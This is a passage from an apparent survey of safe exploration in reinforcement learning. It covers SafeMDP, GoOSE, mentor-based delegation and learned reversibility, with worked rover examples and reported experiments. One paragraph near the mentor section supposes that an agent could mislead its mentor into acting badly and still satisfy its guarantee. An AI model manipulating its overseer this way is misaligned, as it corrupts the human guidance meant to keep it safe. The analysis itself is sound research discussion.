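Moldovan and Abbeel do not guarantee that their agent will ever explore everything it safely could. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove such a guarantee for their SafeMDP algorithm, but they assume the agent knows more. An action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the agent knows which one. It doesn't know each state's safety score, which must never fall below a threshold h. For a rover,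 the score might depend on how steep the ground is.

The agent can judge a state before visiting it because the score is smooth. The scores of two states a distance d apart differ by at most L × d, where L is a known constant (the *Lipschitz constant*). The agent fits its noisy measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and gives a margin of error at every point. It uses this model to calculate a lower limit l(s) and an upper limit u(s) on the score of each state s.

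The agent starts with a small set of states that it knows to be safe. In each round it does the following.

1. It certifies every state s for which some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.
2. From these, it keeps only the *reachable* states, those it can enter in one step from the current safe set.
3. It also requires them to be *returnable*, meaning that a path through certified states leads back to the current safe set. To find these, it takes the states one step from the safe set, then the states one step from those, and so on until it finds no more.
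4. Among the states that might help it certify new ones, it travels to the one with the widest gap between u and l, along a path of safe states, and takes a measurement there.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0, the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and the agent's current square scores at least 0.25. Any square 2 metres away scores at least 0.05, so the agent can certify it. A square 3 metres away might score −0.05, so the agent can't certify it without a closer measurement. If a certified square is at the bottom of a ledge that the agent can drop down but not climb, the agent still doesn't go there until it has certified another way back.

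Because the agent can reach every new state and return from it, it can always move between any two states in its safe set without leaving that set. In effect, it builds up a communicating region inside an environment that may not be communicating as a whole.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer sets in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the entire run. Moldovan and Abbeel's limit applies to each plan, not to the whole run. With the same probability, Turchetta and colleagues' agent finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy ε, after a finite number of measurements. The bound on that number increases with the size of the region and with 1/ε². The region excludes places the agent could reach only by passing through unsafe or uncertified states.

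One test of SafeMDP used a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that wasn't required to keep a way back quickly reached a square it couldn't safely leave. A version that kept this requirement but ignored the safety score crossed the edge of the crater, because every square looked reachable on the known transition map.

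In the test, Turchetta and colleagues used fixed margins of error that were narrower than those in their theorem, because the theorem's settings make the agent very cautious. The narrower margins are meant to keep the agent safe in each round rather than over the whole run. The researchers also tuned the model to the terrain.

### Exploring only where it helps

SafeMDP takes many measurements in places that don't matter to the agent's task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, which keeps the reachability and returnability conditions but takes its goals from another algorithm that needn't be safe. If that algorithm proposes a state that GoOSE can't yet certify, GoOSE takes measurements relevant to that state until it can certify it or rule it out.

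GoOSE also keeps an optimistic set of states, which contains every state that might still turn out to be safe. In 64 route-finding tasks on maps of 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed on average 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. Its worst-case guarantee is similar, so the reduction comes from not mapping safe areas that are irrelevant to the task.

### Unknown and random transitions

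SafeMDP and GoOSE both assume that the agent knows in advance where every action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and the separate safety score. A state counts as safe if the agent can be certain of returning from it to the initial safe set, which is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's idea with δ = 1.

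The transitions themselves must now be smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line that gets muddier away from the centre, and it can't move at all beyond position 9 on either side. A robot that jumped at random was stuck after a few actions. If a jump of 2 from position 3 lands at 5, then with the constants used in the simulation, the same jump from 3.2 must land between 4.4 and 5.6. The robot takes an untried action only if every landing place consistent with its observations is safe.

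This guarantee holds with certainty if the smoothness constants are right. However, the method can require a lot of computation, because the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Both of Bıyık and colleagues' simulations had only one dimension. The method also can't handle random transitions.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding states from which an agent can return to a safe set when transitions are random and the agent knows their probabilities. The algorithm keeps a candidate state if the agent can make progress towards the safe set with positive probability and no risk of leaving the candidate states. After removing the states that fail this test, it tests the rest again, because some may have depended on a removed state. From the states that remain, the agent can return to the safe set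 with probability 1 by trying repeatedly.

If the robot has no rescue, this procedure removes Pit because nothing leads out of it. It then removes Ledge, because the only way back from Ledge risks landing in Pit. The robot therefore never goes to Ledge, whereas a safety level of 0.9 would allow one visit.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 simulated trials on eight maps. The robot moved as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. Their method reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness reached the goal in 35 percent of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65 percent.

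For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition and require only that the agent's next position is safe with high probability. In 425 runs, this version entered unsafe states about 7 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the comparison method. They attribute most of the failures to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. The return guarantee also no longer holds when a robot arm pushes several objects, because a moved object can block the way back.

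An agent that knows the dynamics can keep the return condition in continuous spaces. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated car. The car takes measurements only where it can arrive safely and then return to a known safe set, given how it steers and brakes. The paper's bound on the number of measurements doesn't depend on how finely the space is divided. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) covers an agent that must learn the dynamics. It starts in a known safe set, follows only policies that are safe under its most pessimistic estimate, and is guaranteed to explore as far as it safely can, up to a chosen tolerance.

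Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, reduce the computing time needed to explore safely in SafeMDP's setting. Their reachability and returnability conditions are essentially those of SafeMDP (2016). The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so they replace it with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which can be updated in a short time that doesn't depend on the number of measurements. On a Mars map of 40 by 40 squares, their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. Their agent made no unsafe moves in this test, while the Gaussian process method made one.

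### What the designer has to know in advance

All these methods avoid the impossibility result for the two mirror-image environments because the agent starts with knowledge that the learner there lacks. If an agent considers the two environments equally likely, every first action has about an even chance of trapping it, so no policy has a safety level much above one half. Smoothness wouldn't help unless the agent could infer something about one action's result from the other's.

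The agent needs a safe place to start, or its first action might be fatal. For SafeMDP, one safe state with an action that leads back to it is enough. A rover can easily meet this requirement by parking, but it is harder to meet for a machine that can't just stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bıyık and colleagues suggest using hovering as the safe set for a quadrotor.

It also needs a correct prior or a correct smoothness constant, which is much harder to guarantee. In the example with a threshold of 0, suppose the score can actually change by 0.2 per metre instead of 0.1. The square 2 metres away, which the agent has certified as safe, might then score −0.15. The agent's measurements may not reveal the error before it drives there, because a cliff can begin just beyond the last place it measured. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ has the same weakness, because it is an average over the agent's belief.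 If the agent is wrongly confident that a slope is climbable, a safety level of 0.98 doesn't mean it gets home 98 percent of the time.

In the Mars experiments, much of this knowledge came from data that the rover hadn't collected itself. Moldovan and Abbeel built the rover's prior from satellite measurements. For GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues tuned the model with 1,000 noisy measurements taken at random points on each map, as a stand-in for satellite images. They note that the smoothness constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate in practice, so they used the Gaussian process's own margins of error to decide which states were safe. Planetary exploration suits these methods unusually well because an orbiter can map craters without putting the rover at risk. There may be no safe way to collect similar data in advance when the danger is a drug interaction or a rare fault in a machine.

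Finally, the home state has to be worth returning to. By the same argument as for traps, in a known MDP with no negative rewards, a δ-safe policy keeps, on average, at least a fraction δ of home's long-run value V⁰(s₀) available at recall. This guarantee is useless if home's value is zero. For example, a robot that starts in an inescapable Pit satisfies the condition perfectly whatever it does. In the One-way door with the rewards swapped, an agent with home state A and a high safety level mostly stays in A and misses B's reward of 1 per step.

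The designer must also decide what counts as returning home. If the state includes an odometer reading, any policy that moves the agent fails the test, but if it includes only the agent's map position, a rover that comes back with a broken wheel passes.

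## Can a mentor replace the assumption that mistakes are recoverable?

The exploration methods above depend on what the designer knows before the agent starts. A mentor can supply some of that knowledge during the run. When the agent is unsure of an action, it asks, and the mentor takes over for a step or shows what to do. An agent that asked at every step would only pass on the mentor's decisions, so a useful guarantee requires the agent both to do well compared with some reference policy and to need help less and less often.

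### Delegating when an action might lead into a trap

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or delegate the step to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The mentor's action affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The mentor must be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state s

- the mentor takes only actions in A⁰(s), the actions that keep the long-run value intact;
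- with probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

An ε-sane mentor can be bad at the task. In the first version of the robot example, a mentor might flip a coin to decide whether to stay or move, but never step from Field to Ledge. This mentor is ε-sane for any ε below ½, yet spends half the time at Home and earns only ½ per step. A robot that always delegated would earn no more. To do better, the robot has to learn from the mentor which actions are safe and work out for itself which are best.

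The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a set of transition probabilities with a policy the mentor might be following. The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling) with a safety check added.

1. At the start of each interval of time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current belief, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
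2. Before each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends. If there is any remaining hypothesis under which the mentor would never take that action in that state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. After each step, it updates its belief, using what the mentor did as well as where it ended up. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

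If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check and delegates to the mentor when no action passes.

The check keeps the agent out of traps as long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis. Any action that passes is then one that the real mentor sometimes takes, and the real mentor never gives up long-run value. The probability that the agent mistakenly discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1).

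The agent delegates a limited number of times because it learns something from each delegation. When it delegates a recommended action, it assigns probability at least η to hypotheses under which the mentor takes that action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses under which the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor therefore gives the agent, on average, information of order ηε. Its initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε).

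In the mirror-image environments, the agent needs to delegate only once. Suppose it draws the hypothesis under which action a is safe. Under the other hypothesis the mentor would never take a, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent can then act alone. It loses nothing in either environment.

A smaller η makes the agent safer but increases the number of delegations. Kosoy sets η in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and proves that as γ tends to 1,

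- regret against the best policy from the same starting state is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4);
- the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

An agent can collect a total reward of at most 1/(1 − γ), so the share it loses is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), which tends to zero as γ approaches 1. If we ignore the other factors, an agent with γ = 0.9999, which looks about 10,000 steps ahead, loses 10 percent of the possible reward and delegates 10 times. An agent that looks 100 million steps ahead loses 1 percent and delegates 100 times.

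Those other factors can be very large. The regret bound grows as N^(3/2), so with a thousand hypotheses it is informative only if the agent looks more than about 10¹⁸ steps ahead. If the regret is averaged over the hypotheses instead of bounded for each one, about a million steps are enough. The theorem also assumes finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ in advance.

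### Mentee: asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for a much larger class, all computable environments. It starts with a prior over these environments and another over the policies its mentor might follow. The mentor need not be sane in Kosoy's sense, or even competent. Mentee normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, and explores only by handing control to the mentor.

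It decides when to do so by estimating how much it would learn. Information gain measures how far new observations would move its beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. At each step, Mentee defers with probability

β = Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over k < m of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (c/m) V(m, k)).

V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β cannot exceed 1. The sum includes estimates from recent steps so that, if m steps of mentoring looked worthwhile, the mentor has a reasonable chance of staying in control for all of them.

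Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon. With probability 1, β tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy. Mentee's priors have finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, but it would gain an infinite amount if β exceeded some positive level infinitely often. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over, so it would detect if the mentor's policy were better than its own.

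This guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's *current* situation, so Mentee satisfies it even in Pit. The theorem also gives no convergence rate for either result.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. It can still enter a trap while exploiting, if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The risk may be greater than that suggests, because a policy that maximizes expected reward under uncertainty can also try unknown actions. If Mentee's prior assigns a high enough expected reward to walking to Ledge, Mentee can go there without asking the mentor.

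Mentee updates its beliefs about the mentor and about the environment separately. So if the mentor always walks around a certain square, Mentee learns that the mentor does this but doesn't infer that the square is dangerous. Kosoy's agent can infer this because each of its hypotheses covers the environment and the mentor together.

The experiment used a simulated 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. Each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, which, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three are asymptotically optimal agents, and they explored until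 they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps.

The set-up suited Mentee well. Mentee's prior gave each untested cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap and the same chance of being a dispenser, so entering such a cell meant an expected loss of 7.5 per step from the trap, against an expected gain of about 0.19 from the dispenser. Mentee therefore had good reason to stay out unless the mentor led it there, and the gap in the guarantee hardly mattered. Mentee also modelled possible mentors as choosing at random among some subset of the four directions in each cell, which closely matched the real mentor.

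### When the agent never sees the same state twice

Kosoy's theorem needs a finite set of states, and the theorem for Mentee gives no rate. In a 2026 paper on irreversible dynamics in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Plaut and colleagues give a rate for MDPs with infinitely many states, without assuming anything about which states the agent can reach. They argue that in the real world an agent never meets exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on asking the mentor once about each state.

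Their agent instead transfers advice between similar states. They represent each state by a point in n-dimensional space and assume what they call *local generalization*. If π^m is the mentor's policy, then for any two states s and s′,

‖P(s, π^m(s)) − P(s, π^m(s′))‖ ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left side compares two actions in state s, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in s′. It is the largest difference that the choice between them could make to the probability of any set of next states. If L is 0.1 per metre, copying what the mentor did half a metre away changes the probability of a disaster by at most 5 percentage points.

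Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer, or nature, encodes the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only size. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it must be able to measure how far its current state is from earlier ones.

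### Why the total risk has to shrink

The proof uses a problem that Plaut and colleagues introduced in their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe. In that model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the *product* of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. It never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

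Ordinary regret guarantees are too weak for this problem. Suppose an agent adds a risk of 1/√T at each step of a T-step run. The average risk tends to zero as T grows, which would satisfy the usual standard. But in a run of 10,000 steps, the risk is 1 percent per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* added risk to tend to zero as T grows. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in longer runs.

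A mentor can replace the assumption that mistakes are recoverable only if the agent also knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. If the mentor could be following any policy, every algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even with local generalization and a mentor who would certainly have avoided the catastrophe.

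One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor of the mentor's actions. For a list of 1,024 policies, d is at most 10, because the predictor can follow the majority of the policies still consistent with the evidence, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

But some very simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension. One example is the class of mentors who turn back whenever a slope is steeper than some unknown limit, because an adversary can keep presenting slopes closer and closer to the limit. The guarantee still covers these mentors if the next state is random enough that no adversary could choose slopes so precisely. The mentor class then needs only a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker requirement, and the slope-limit class meets it.

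### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues start from a standard prediction problem in which the agent learns the mentor's action after every step. They then use three reductions to turn a solution to this problem into one for MDPs with irreversible actions.

1. *From constant to occasional answers.* The agent asks at random on about k of the T steps, and updates its predictor only then. The bound on its expected number of mistakes rises from d to dT/k.
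2. *From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.* Before taking the predicted action, the agent looks for an earlier state within a distance ρ where it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is one, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, a wrong prediction that passes this test adds at most Lρ to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lρ × dT/k.
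3. *From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.* The same algorithm, without any change, loses at most about T times the total added risk in an MDP.

For example, take a one-dimensional world with T = 1,000,000, L = 0.1 and d = 10. Plaut and colleagues' settings give k ≈ 31,600 and ρ = 0.001. The predictor makes at most about 316 mistakes on average, and each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most 3.2 percent, and the agent loses at most about 32,000 of a possible million units of reward. Besides asking the mentor random questions, the agent has to ask in unfamiliar states, up to about 1,000 times per action for each unit of length explored.

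The last reduction works because the algorithm never observes the payoffs, so its guarantee holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Avoiding catastrophe under one payoff function wouldn't be enough, since a robot that stays at Home forever never falls into Pit but can still earn nothing. The guarantee also covers payoff functions under which being stuck at Home is the catastrophe. The agent therefore can't end up in worse states than the mentor very often under any of these functions.

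### Splitting regret between states and actions

To make this precise, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor from the same starting state. They split the regret in two by adding and subtracting the reward the mentor would earn in the agent's place at each step.

- *State-based regret* is what the mentor earns in the mentor's own states, minus what the mentor would earn in the agent's states.
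- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

Suppose the mentor stays in Field, while the robot without a rescue walks to Ledge, tries to return and falls into Pit. The robot's action-based regret is zero throughout, because its last step in Field gives a reward of 1 whichever way it goes, and every action on Ledge or in Pit gives 0. Its loss is entirely state-based and equals 1 per step from when it reaches Ledge.

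Local generalization limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. If the total added risk is R, the agent's probability of being in any given set of bad states exceeds the mentor's by at most about R at any time. The agent therefore loses at most about R per step from being in worse states, or at most about TR over T steps. The loss from its actions is much smaller.

With k and ρ chosen to balance the terms, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), ignoring factors such as L, d and the extent of the states the agent visits. Both are sublinear, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance and asks less and less often, though this takes an extremely long time in high dimensions.

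| Dimension n | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) at a million steps | Steps before it falls to a tenth of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

Irreversibility does not cause most of this slowness. Plaut and colleagues note that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every error. In this respect, the mentor replaces the assumption of recoverability without slowing the agent down, but someone has to answer the agent's questions.

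### What each guarantee assumes

| | Kosoy | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | MDPs with finitely many states | all computable environments | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalization |
| Mentor | never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | any policy the prior allows for | any deterministic policy in a known class |
| Agent's prior knowledge | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | priors that include the truth | the class of policies, and distances between states |
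| Reference policy | the best policy, from the start | the mentor's, from the agent's current situation | the mentor's, from the start |
| Requests for help | about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | a rate that tends to zero at no stated speed | about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Kosoy's agent can do almost as well as the best possible policy even with a mediocre mentor, but only if that mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues do not require a perfectly safe mentor, but their agent is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. They describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of the environment. This is accurate, but the agent does need a reliable measure of similarity and a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and these amount to substantial knowledge.

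*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) relies on a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and asks for a *rollout*, a report of what happens when that policy runs. The provider of the rollout need not judge what is safe, but must be able to run the policy without harming the learner, for example in a simulator or on an expendable copy. In a large class of multichain MDPs, the learner asks for only about log T steps of rollout and has regret of order √T, with regret defined in a way adapted to this kind of help. These rates are far better than those in the table. However, the state space must be finite, and the bounds contain a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that this quantity makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T in the worst case.

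### Mentors who err, change their minds or go home

Real mentors make mistakes, and Kosoy's theorem is sensitive to even the rarest ones. Suppose the mentor steps from Field to Ledge once in a billion steps. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor then takes that action with positive probability, so the action passes the safety check and the agent may take it as often as its current policy recommends. The theory can be extended to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with a probability far below ε, but the designer then has to know both that probability and ε to get the best bound.

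An agent that only has to match its mentor copes better with some of the mentor's errors. In Plaut and colleagues' model, if the mentor always handles a certain kind of state badly, the agent may copy the error without incurring regret, so it is about as safe as the mentor but no safer. The model requires the mentor to take the same action whenever the state is the same, so it still does not cover occasional slips, such as those of a surgeon's hand.

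The mentor could veto dangerous actions instead of demonstrating safe ones. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better method when the mentor can recognize danger as it arises, since it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they expect that in complex environments, some dangerous sequences of actions will be so unfamiliar that a person would neither think of carrying them out nor recognize them as dangerous. A mentor can't be relied on to veto such sequences but can still demonstrate safe behavior.

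An agent can also influence its mentor. In the models of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's policy depends only on the current state, so the agent's past actions can make the mentor careless or misinformed only if the state records the effect. Mentee's mentor may respond to the whole history, but the guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor would do now. If Mentee had misled its mentor into acting badly, matching that behaviour would be enough to satisfy the guarantee.

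*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier account of the theory, addresses influence directly by allowing for "corrupt" states, in which the mentor and the reward signal are no longer reliable. It treats these states much like traps. The agent avoids them by taking only actions that an uncorrupted mentor might take. The post concedes that this approach is unrealistic for human mentors, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe. The same assumption means that the model can't describe an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes that people could not prevent themselves.

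Recognizing an unfamiliar state is another weak point. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to measure distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem, but they argue that measuring distances is still easier than constructing a full encoding of the agent's situation. If the agent mistakes a new kind of state for a familiar one, it acts without asking the mentor, and the proof does not limit the damage. Kosoy's agent and Mentee do not measure distances, but they can similarly be confident about an action that no mentor would take if the truth is missing from their hypotheses.

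Finally, the mentor may not be available. All three agents get their answer before anything else happens, which is realistic for a robot that can safely wait on Ledge but not for a car at speed. The number of questions is also a practical problem. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 89 hours to answer 32,000 questions and about 1,480 hours to answer 534,000. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could replace many of the questions. They would also like agents to learn caution from bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person does after serious food poisoning, but their model cannot represent this.

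Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. For years, parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. During those years, the child is supposed to learn enough to judge, for the rest of its life, which unknown things are too dangerous to try. None of the three guarantees covers an agent whose mentor leaves for good.

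## Can an agent learn which actions can be undone?

An agent without a mentor, a prior or a known smoothness constant has only its own experience to tell it which actions it can undo. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, whose work appears below, define the quantity it needs to estimate. The *degree of reversibility* of action a in state s is

φ(s, a) = sup over π of P(the agent returns to s, if it takes a in s and then follows π),

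and φ_K(s, a) is the same with a limit of K steps. For the walk from Field to Ledge without a rescue, φ is 0.9.

From experience, the agent learns φ_π, the chance of returning under the policy π it followed, rather than φ. This chance is never more than φ and can be far less. If the robot always stays on Ledge once it gets there, it never returns to Field, so φ_π is 0.

### A potential that rises along one-way transitions

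Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number h(s) that tends to rise as time passes. The training data are runs of an agent that acts at random, with no rewards or labels. In one version, the network maximizes

E[h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] − λ E[(h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ))²].

The first term rewards any increase in h from one step to the next, and the second penalizes changes in either direction. Suppose the agent can move between two states only directly, and a fraction p of its crossings go forward. The optimal increase in h is then (2p − 1)/(2λ), which is zero if the agent crosses equally often in both directions and largest if it never comes back.

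Suppose the robot without a rescue starts in Field and acts at random until it falls. On average it walks to Ledge 10 times and back 9 times, so the potential h rises only 1/19 as much from Field to Ledge as from Ledge to Pit. h therefore rises mainly at the fall, although the mistake was walking to Ledge. Rahaman and colleagues subtract a multiple of each rise from the reward, and the agent has to learn which earlier steps lead to these penalties.

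They tested this on a 7 by 7 grid where each cell had an even chance of holding a vase, which broke if the agent entered the cell. After training on 4,096 random runs of 128 steps, h stayed flat while the agent moved about and rose by a similar amount with each broken vase. An agent with the penalty broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, perhaps partly because some layouts had no vase-free route. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the player pushed a box against a wall.

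The potential h also rises with harmless one-way changes. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, h rose at every step, though most of the jumps for vases remained visible. The odometer described earlier would have the same effect. h can also fail to show that a change is slow to undo. If the robot can be rescued and the recording is long enough, every rise in h on the way to Pit is cancelled by a drop on the way home. The best h is then nearly flat, even though each fall disables the robot for a hundred steps.

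### Guessing which observation came first

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) approach this problem by training a network to predict which of two observations came first. They take both observations from the same run, at most w steps apart, and shuffle them. The correct answer is known from the recorded order.

If the agent can't get from s′ back to s, then s always comes first whenever both occur, so the network can learn to guess correctly every time. If the agent keeps going back and forth, both orders are about equally common and no guess does better than a coin flip. Let φ̄_π(s, a) be the probability that s comes after the state s′ that action a leads to, given that both occur in the run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the distance between observations,

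φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a)/2.

So if s comes second in only 5 percent of pairs, the agent's chance of returning under its current policy is at most 10 percent.

A low estimate doesn't rule out a return under some other policy. To rule one out, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the agent takes every action in every state with probability above some ρ, and prove that φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ ρᴷφ_K(s, a)/2. This bound is very weak when the way back is long. In one Sokoban position they show, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. If the agent chooses evenly among four moves, the estimate would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion to rule out a return of that length. The practical method uses much higher thresholds, such as 0.2, so the theorem doesn't account for its success, which depends on the network and the data.

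The agent can use its estimate of an action's reversibility to penalize its reward, though it may still take an irreversible action if the reward is high enough. It can also use the estimate as a filter, rejecting any action that scores too low and drawing another.

With the penalty, an agent solved every level in a set of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles and learned faster than the same agent without it. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the filter on a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 50,000 steps, where staying in states from which the agent can recover is almost the same as succeeding. They trained the classifier on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average, then used it to filter the actions of a policy that was still random. With a suitable threshold, this policy kept the pole up seemingly without limit, while two standard deep learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

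### Learning the way back

Both methods above detect returns that happen anyway, whereas *Leave no Trace* trains a second policy to bring them about. The agent alternates between a forward policy, which is rewarded for the task, and a reset policy, which is rewarded for getting close to the starting states. Before each forward action, the agent checks the reset policy's expected future reward after that action (its Q-value). If the value is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over.

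If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability of getting back. The check is therefore a learned version of Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level. With a perfect reset policy and no discounting, the robot's walk to Ledge would have a value of 0.9, and any threshold above 0.9 would block it.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without making learning take longer. A simulated arm that could push a puck out of its own reach learned its task with half as many manual resets as ordinary training. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, since it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

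The agent asks for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. Allowing more attempts reduces the number of requests but leaves the agent stuck for longer. For the arm, going from one attempt to four cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 and reduced the reward by less than 25 percent.

### Asking for a few labels

A person can often see at a glance that a state is irreversible, for example when an object has fallen off a table. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier on such judgments but asks for very few. A state counts as irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to its starting region, so every later state in the run is irreversible too. The agent can therefore use binary search to find where it got stuck. It asks about the middle state of the run, then about the middle of whichever half contains the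 change, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 answers are enough to label every state.

The agent learns to avoid irreversible states because it treats them as giving a reward below the worst real reward forever. The agent asks for a reset when the classifier estimates that the current state has a less than one-half chance of being reversible. It therefore asks for help after it classifies its state as irreversible, whereas agents with mentors ask before they act.

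In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 states. The agent needed 80 resets in a task where a robot arm moved a mug and 124 in one where it inserted a peg, or about one every 25,000 steps. *Leave no Trace* and the order classifier needed far more resets in the same tests, though neither used human labels.

The label only records whether a way back exists. Ledge counts as reversible because the robot can get back to Field, even though one attempt in ten ends in Pit. The agent has to learn that risk from the penalty on Pit. Xie and colleagues also bound the value lost through classification errors, but the bound depends on the largest error in any state. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 makes the bound at least as large as everything the agent could have earned.

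### Taking the step back

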